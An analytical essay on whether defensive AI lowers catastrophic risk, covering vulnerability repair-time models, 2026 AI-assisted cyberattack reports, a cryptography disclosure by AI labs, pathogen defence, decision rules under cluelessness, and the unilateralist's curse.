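If attackers take 300 days on average to find a particular flaw and the repair takes 30 days, then λT is 0.1 and the chance that they find the flaw before it is repaired is 9.5 percent. The table shows what happens if AI makes the attackers' search ten times as fast.

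| Attackers search ten times as fast, and | λT | Chance that attackers find the flaw first |
|---|---|---|
| repair still takes 30 days | 1 | 63% |
| repair takes 3 days | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| repair takes 1 day | 0.03 | 3.3% |
| repair takes 30 days, but defenders get the tool 15 days before attackers do | 0.55 | 42% |
| repair takes 30 days, but defenders get the tool 30 days before attackers do | 0.1 | 9.5% |

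AI therefore lowers this chance only if it shortens repair by a larger factor than it speeds up the attackers' search. The last two rows assume that defenders find the flaw on their first day with the tool. Under that assumption, early access that lasts as long as the repair removes all of the added risk, but early access half that long removes much less than half of it. The figures exclude flaws that attackers found before the defenders did.

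If the stock of flaws is finite, the danger is temporary. For example, a large program might have 1,000 old flaws, with developers adding five new ones a year, and defenders might use AI to find all the old ones in the first year. If repairs take 30 days, attackers reach about 630 of the old flaws before they are fixed, and after that only about three flaws a year. If repairs take three days, attackers reach about 95 in the first year and then one every two years. The software ends up much safer in both cases, but a single bad year could be enough for a catastrophe.

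A more elaborate model also supports spending on faster response. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in responding to attacks, and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender should put all the extra money into faster response. Compared with spending on finding flaws alone, this cuts the expected time that a system stays compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the defender should put extra money into both. These numbers depend on assumed costs, but AI is making attacks cheaper, and the case for faster response is strongest when attacks are cheap.

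Average risk can hide a large increase for organisations that repair software slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that customers of companies such as Apple and Google benefit somewhat from those companies' security spending, but many also run software of their own that nobody else will fix. Suppose that nine organisations in ten cut their repair time from 30 days to three, while the tenth still takes 300. If attackers search ten times as fast, the nine are as safe as before, but the chance that attackers find a flaw in the tenth's software before it is repaired rises from 63 percent to almost 100. The average across all the organisations rises only from 15 to 19 percent. A water company with old equipment is more likely than a software company to be in the slow tenth.

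### What defenders have achieved

In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven automated systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. By DARPA's count they found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11. The systems were better at finding flaws than at repairing them, and the competition didn't require repairs to be installed on users' machines.

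The number of security repairs grew quickly in 2026. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand in a month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That may not last, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against anyone who is slow to install the update.

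AI companies have tried to give defenders a lead. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it planned to limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a lead lasts only until attackers get a model that is about as good. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter that called the time left to strengthen defences "a limited window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes this window as a matter of months. Many signatories sell AI or security products, so they have good information but also a commercial interest in urgency.

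### Why more attacks don't settle the question

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that people had written to test their own defences. This is direct evidence that attackers can get hold of defensive tools. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said that they used no new weaknesses and that the tools gave the attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get.

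Other countries reported similar trouble. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, as Nippon.com recounts in *Double Trouble*, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October's total would be more than eight times the monthly figure in spring. AI may have contributed to many of the breaches. On 5 December, *Newsweek* reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

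These figures compare the autumn of 2026 with earlier months, but the effect of defensive AI is the difference between that autumn and the same autumn without it, which nobody can observe. If breaches rose from 200 a month to 1,600 but would have risen to 3,000 without AI-assisted repairs, defensive AI prevented 1,400 a month. If they would have risen only to 1,000, because attackers would have lacked tools that defenders built, it caused 600 a month. The general-purpose models that help attackers would mostly exist anyway, because companies build them to write ordinary software. That makes the first case more plausible, although the misused testing software is evidence for the second.

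The harm from defensive AI is easier to see than the benefit, because attacks prevented by repairing a flaw leave no record. The number of breaches is also only a proxy for catastrophic risk. A thousand thefts of customer records matter less than one attack that cuts off power to a continent, and a change in the number of thefts is weak evidence of a change in the chance of such an attack.

Attackers' abilities are also still growing. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to reconsider their risk after Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step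 Change* (2026). Connecting less equipment gives attackers fewer places to search, and patching faster shortens T.

### The cryptography case of December 2026

Some weaknesses take years to repair. Much of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments private depends on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. If somebody finds an easier way to solve one of these problems, people have to replace the method in every browser, bank and satellite that uses it. People have already begun one such replacement, moving to post-quantum cryptography because future quantum computers could break widely used methods.

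On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They also said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which protects websites and online banking.

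Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects the government's own, had pressed the operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, adds that an executive order earlier in the year had already brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030.

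The repair-time formula describes the trade-off that the companies and the government faced. Suppose that a hostile government has a roughly 10 percent chance per year of finding the same weakness (λ = 0.1), and that replacing the vulnerable cryptography takes four years. The chance that it finds the weakness before the replacement is finished is 33 percent. If a public warning cuts the replacement time to a year and a half, the chance falls to 14 percent. But rivals also learn from the warning that there is something to find, so λ may rise. With these figures, the warning increases the risk only if it multiplies λ by more than about 2.7. Withholding the methods, as the companies did, limits the rise in λ without slowing the replacement, but it cannot protect secret messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

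Accounts differ on whether the NSA also tried to stop the research. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also says that the Trump administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA has since disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). OpenAI had reportedly acted on its own in mid-November, when its chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

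*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing such research. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she argues that halting legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making such discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. People trust a cryptographic method because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

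Her argument shows that a pause can't keep a discovery from adversaries for ever, but defenders only need it to stay hidden until they have replaced the weak method, so a delay could be enough. VandeHei reports that the companies think they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A pause might lower λ considerably if rivals are more likely to steal the discovery than to make it themselves. If they are about as good at the mathematics as the companies, it would hardly lower λ and would leave other weaknesses for them to find first. Better security at the companies would also reduce theft, without giving rivals that opportunity.

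Researchers can avoid most of the dilemma by looking for weaknesses in a method before anyone depends on it. In July, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. No production system used HAWK, so there was nothing to repair. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was just choosing its new methods, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on (quoted in Willison, 2026).

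That exception is a reason for some caution about the new standards. On 30 November Anthropic published research on a quantum attack against the mathematics behind two of them. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical resources, and the weaknesses in the joint statement are unrelated to it. Still, Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The NSA stresses that organisations should be able to replace their cryptography easily, whatever they use now. An organisation that can do this has a smaller T for every weakness found later.

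### From software to pathogens

Whether defensive AI lowers risk depends mainly on how much it speeds up repairs compared with attackers' search for weaknesses, and on how much of their ability attackers would have had anyway. If the number of weaknesses is finite, defenders can eventually catch up, and early access helps them if it lasts long enough to make the repairs. For well-maintained software, these conditions suggest that risk will fall in the long run, after a dangerous transition. They are less favourable for old equipment that nobody maintains, and even less so for biological attacks.

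| | Software | Cryptography | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a repair take? | Hours to months, or never on neglected systems | Years | Months or years for a new vaccine |
| Can defenders run out of weaknesses to fix? | Possibly, within one program | Only if the replacement has none | Not one pathogen at a time |
| What does it cost to copy the repair? | Almost nothing | A great deal of work at each organisation | Another dose for every person |

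Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later research, but their account of missile defence suggests why what holds for software may not hold for pathogens. They think missile defence probably favours the attacker however much both sides invest, because interceptors sometimes miss and nobody can fill the sky with them. If each interceptor stops its target 80 percent of the time and half of the missiles that get through hit, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Defence against pathogens has the same difficulty if each one needs its own vaccine, since there are far more possible pathogens than anyone could prepare for.

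Knowing about a threat also does less to remove it in biology than in computer security, so a lead in AI helps the defender less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

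But a tool for biological defence need not help attackers as much as a tool that finds software flaws. Better air filtration works against many airborne pathogens at once, so it provides some of the coverage that separate vaccines can't. AI that spots an unusual outbreak early gives defenders more time without helping anyone to cause one. Similarly, the safeguards that forecasters expected to offset most of the added biological risk from AI restricted access to models and to synthetic DNA. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that looking for ways to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours. In biology, that means preferring research on detection, filtration and faster vaccine production to defensive research that must first discover how a pathogen could become more dangerous.

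## How should one act when the direction stays unknown?

A government may have to decide whether to fund research on dangerous pathogens before anyone knows whether the research would raise or lower the risk. The usual advice is to choose the option with the best expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose funding the research has a 55% chance of lowering the probability of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by 2 points. On average, funding lowers the risk by 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.2 points, so by this rule the government should fund it.

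A decision-maker would do much better to learn the direction first. There is a 55 percent chance of finding the action helpful and taking it, for a gain of 2 points, and a 45 percent chance of finding it harmful and doing nothing. The average gain is then 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 without the information, so the information is worth 0.9 points. If the possible benefit and harm are the same size, perfect information is worth that size multiplied by the probability of the less likely direction. It is therefore most valuable when the odds are close to even, as Karnofsky thought they were for a typical AI safety project.

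Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that finds the right direction 80 percent of the time would raise the average gain from 0.2 to 0.7 points, and one that is right 60 percent of the time would raise it only to 0.3. A study that is right 55 percent of the time or less would not raise it at all, because the odds of a gain would still be at least even after a discouraging result, and the government would have no reason to change its decision.

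### Waiting, testing and undoing

Research takes time, and an action may have less effect if it starts later. If delay shrinks the possible benefit and the possible harm equally, waiting for a perfect study is worthwhile as long as the action keeps more than 18 percent of its effect (0.2 ÷ 1.1). For the study that is right 60 percent of the time, the threshold is two-thirds.

Delay does more harm when the danger grows in the meantime. In the earlier cryptography example, with λ = 0.1 per year, a hostile government had a 33 percent chance (1 − e^(−0.4)) of finding the weakness during the four years that the replacement took. If defenders first spent a year studying the replacement, that chance would rise to 39 percent (1 − e^(−0.5)).

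Sometimes people can learn the direction only by trying the action. Suppose its effect builds up evenly over twenty years and the direction becomes clear after two. If the government can then stop a harmful action and the harm stops growing, the average gain is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 1.01 points, nearly as good as knowing the direction from the start. If the government cannot stop the action, the average gain is only 0.2 points. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, two years without one give almost no evidence about the direction, so the government would need to watch an intermediate sign, such as the building permits in the levee example.

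Even a small trial can be irreversible. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. American microbiologists were more careful in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming. The pause lasted less than a year, and they could still do the experiments afterwards.

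### Simple and complex cluelessness

These calculations all start from a probability, but it is often unclear how one could arrive at a figure such as 0.55. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

Helping an old woman across the road delays her, her helper and the people they pass by a few seconds. That is enough to change which child some couple conceives, and therefore everything that follows from that child's life. Greaves argues that such effects are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 remote effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, their sum is on average about 80 units from zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit of helping her. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50 percent sure that helping her will turn out better than not helping.

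This is simple cluelessness, and Greaves thinks it should not affect decisions. It is just as plausible that helping the woman would lead to a murderous dictator as that not helping her would, so such remote effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two choices.

The philosopher James Lenman objected to reasoning of this kind because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can contradict itself. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are red and not red, or 1/10 if they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People sensibly use restricted versions all the time, for example when they give heads a probability of 1/2 for a coin they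 have never examined.

Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect an act's remote effects to be better than those of the alternative, other specific reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving away bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children may make the population larger, but parents may have fewer children once they expect them to survive. A larger population might be good or bad. Foreign money for health care might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

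The asteroid programme has the same structure. The arguments that nuclear weapons deter wars and that they make wars worse rest on different kinds of evidence, and Baum had no standard way to weigh them. However, his question was narrower than Greaves's, which concerns the value of all consequences for all time. An analyst of catastrophic risk can leave open whether a larger population is good, but still has to ask whether it makes a catastrophe more likely.

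Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also involves strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed.

### Ranges of probabilities

One response to complex cluelessness is to settle on a best guess anyway and maximise expected value, which Greaves accepts may be right. She also explores the view that when the evidence does not favour one probability over others, a rational person should keep all of them, and so believe a set of probabilities, often a range, instead of a single number. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes holding such a set from distrusting an exact figure or expecting to revise it. Someone who says 0.55 and expects to change her mind can still act on 0.55 today, whereas someone with a range has suspended judgment between the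 values in it.

*A note against the maximality rule* (2026) gives the example of a person who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk at 0.45 to 0.65. If the pause would either raise or lower the risk by 2 points, its expected effect ranges from an increase of 0.2 points to a decrease of 0.6 points. What she should do depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | When it accepts an option | Verdict |
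|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No other option is better on every probability in the range | Pausing and not pausing are both acceptable |
| Liberal rule | The option is best on at least one probability | Both are acceptable |
| Restrictive rule | No other option is better on any probability | Neither is acceptable |
| Supervaluational rule | Definitely, if the option is acceptable on every probability; definitely not, if it is unacceptable on every probability | No definite answer |
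| Gamma-maxmin | Its expected result on the least favourable probability is at least as good as any other option's | Do not pause |

Not pausing leaves the risk unchanged whatever the probability, so applying gamma-maxmin to changes in risk means pausing only if every probability in the range favours it. This rule is too strict, because it would reject the pause even if the range ran from 0.49 to 0.99, where the expected effect would run from an increase of 0.04 points to a decrease of 1.96.

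Mogensen (2019) points out in *Maximal cluelessness* that gamma-maxmin can also require people to pay to avoid free information. Suppose a woman can bet on a fair coin that has already landed, winning $10 on heads and losing $8 on tails, for an average gain of $1. She puts the chance of rain in a distant town at 10 to 90 percent. A friend offers to tell her whether "the coin landed heads" and "it is raining there" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, heads becomes as probable as rain, so its probability also runs from 10 to 90 percent. At 10 percent the bet loses $6.20 on average, so under the rule she must refuse it. If they do not match, heads is as probable as no rain, and she must refuse for the same reason. She can work this out in advance, so she would pay up to $1 not to be told.

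Maximality has the opposite fault of permitting too much. In a problem Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, somebody offers a person two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if a statement is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of the statement ranges from 20 to 80 percent, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, so maximality allows the person to refuse both.

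Maximality can allow an option that is not the best at any probability. Suppose treatment A saves ten patients if a disease is viral and none if it is bacterial, B does the reverse, and C saves four either way. Suppose also that the probability of a virus could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. At each probability in that range, A or B saves at least five patients on average, so C is never best. But A does worse than C when the probability is below 40 percent, and B does worse than C when it is above 60 percent. Maximality therefore allows C, because neither A nor B is better than C throughout the range.

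The liberal rule excludes C, but it also forbids some choices that many reasonable people make. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but also prefer to win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense if there are fewer than 30 black balls and the second if there are more than 30, so no single probability supports both. Maximality, unlike the liberal rule, lets people avoid unknown odds in this way.

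The restrictive rule permits no option in cases like the pause, but the person still has to act. Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but it gives no more help in making them. Robust decision making only postpones the problem, since somebody still has to judge how likely the remaining bad conditions are.

### Nets, wishes and the far future

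Mogensen finds maximality plausible enough that nobody should draw conclusions that conflict with it, and he compares two charities to show how much it would permit. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Nearly everyone who wants to do the most good would choose the Against Malaria Foundation, but the long-run effects of the two donations could be far larger than the immediate ones. If a reasonable range of probabilities includes some on which giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more harm in the long run, maximality permits a donation to either charity.

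*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with invented numbers. Saving the child with nets is worth 10 units, and granting the wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that they run out is 30 percent if the money goes to wishes and anywhere from 30 to 80 percent if it goes to nets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. The nets are better only if the chance of running out when the money goes to them is below 36 percent.

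Mogensen concedes he cannot prove that the range should be so wide. He is inclined to think the usual ranking of charities is correct, but he knows of no decision theory that supports it while also giving serious weight to the far future and accounting for how uncertain people are. He doubts that charities working to prevent human extinction avoid the problem, because there is little evidence that their work succeeds.

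Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means basing a decision on the effects one is not clueless about. In their example, this leaves 10 units for the child with malaria against 1 for the child with the wish, so bracketing favours the nets. They recognise that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but argue that this need not lead people to give up value for nothing. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) defends a version that considers each affected person separately and sets aside anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better.

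Bracketing is much less helpful for a measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. If nobody can tell whether the measure raises or lowers the risk, bracketing sets that effect aside and leaves only the known effects, which may be little more than the cost. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours projects with near-term benefits.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), arguing that people are uncertain which future will happen and also cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter. He sets out the argument in three premises in *Cluelessness*, a summary from June 2026.

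1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, a person must expect that an idealised version of herself, who could consider every consequence, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no grounds for such an expectation.
3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences for the whole future is that coarse.

Concern for the good of everyone therefore does not justify preferring any action over another. People can still be honest and compassionate, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

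William MacAskill and Nate Soares have replied that the unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out in expectation, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this does not make the two sides exactly equal. Discovering an overlooked consequence gives people evidence about what else they may have overlooked, but it is unclear whether that evidence suggests the rest is good or bad on balance.

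Richard Ngo has objected that people also overlook things in ordinary decisions, where they are presumably not clueless. DiGiovanni responds that the difference is one of degree. He thinks a comparison fails once it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that judgments about the whole future depend on such choices while much simpler ones do not. Judging whether an action would cause a particular catastrophe within twenty years falls in between, because people can observe some of the intermediate steps. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that the argument does not specify who "we" are, the people it supposedly leaves without justification.

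A commenter on the 2026 summary made a more practical objection. If the argument is wrong, people should do what they already thought best, and if it is right, no other action is any better, so they might as well carry on as before. DiGiovanni replied that they would have lost their original reasons for doing so, and that other values could guide them instead. The commenter's reasoning works if nothing else is at stake, but most measures against catastrophe cost money or restrict people's freedom. If a measure's effect on the risk gives no reason to take it, the expense or the restrictions are reasons not to.

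In August 2026 an online forum held a contest for criticisms of the argument. Aldred (2026), in *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that the contest drew 76 essays and that none significantly changed the judges' minds. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges and the third, Jesse Clifton, co-wrote the bracketing paper.

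One of the winning essays argued that even people who hold a range of probabilities, not a single one, can rule out some options. In the example with three treatments, tossing a coin to choose between A and B saves five patients on average whatever the probability of a virus, so it is better than C throughout the range. A judge replied that this helps little in choosing among the remaining options, because an option may be best at one probability and terrible at another.

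In another winning entry, Magnus Vinding objected that the verdict under maximality changes too abruptly. In the AI example, the pause is optional if the range starts at 0.49 and required if it starts at 0.51. He proposed measuring how strongly a range favours an option, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the range of 0.45 to 0.65, the pause scores 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. It scores about 0.9 if the range starts at 0.49 and 1.1 if it starts at 0.51, so the score changes gradually. DiGiovanni's side can reasonably answer, as one judge did, that the ends of such ranges are too vague to support exact scores.

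### The unilateralist's curse

When several people could each take an action alone, a rule that merely permits it will often lead to someone taking it, since only one of them has to act. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a discovery that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

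Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when no one is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on whoever has the most optimistic estimate, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. The curse is weaker if the actors tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten laboratories are always right or wrong together, the chance of publication is only 10 percent.

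The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence before any of them acts. But they may not know who the others are, they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing the evidence may itself be dangerous.

An actor who cannot consult the others can require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. She should ask how good the action would be if she were the most optimistic of them all, because her decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a model in which the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 when there are two actors, and 1 when there are four.

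The actors can also leave the decision to the group by following existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though it would not correct that person's mistakes.

These remedies have a downside when the act is good. The table gives the chance that the act happens with ten independent actors, where a majority means at least six.

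| The act | Chance that each actor judges it good | Anyone may act | Majority vote | Everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 65% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| Good, and easy to recognise | 90% | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |
| Good, but hard to recognise | 30% | 97% | 5% | Almost zero |

A majority vote works very well if most people judge correctly, but it blocks nearly every good idea that most people misjudge. Requiring everyone to agree creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one pessimist can stop a good act. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example.

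Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that the world might not have been better if people had followed the paper's advice in the past. Ellsberg, who devised the urn problem, also leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. The officials with access to them would probably have voted to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have voted differently, and that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their concession in arguing that acting alone has mostly been beneficial.

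Such an act can be hard to judge even afterwards. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

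Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that institutions often deal with the curse already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. His example of a rare disaster is modified flu viruses escaping from a laboratory. When critics raised this danger, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities, whose errors were unlikely to be independent of their own. Armstrong also wants large technology companies to be more cautious than small ones, because regulators would find it harder to withdraw a harmful product that millions of people already liked.
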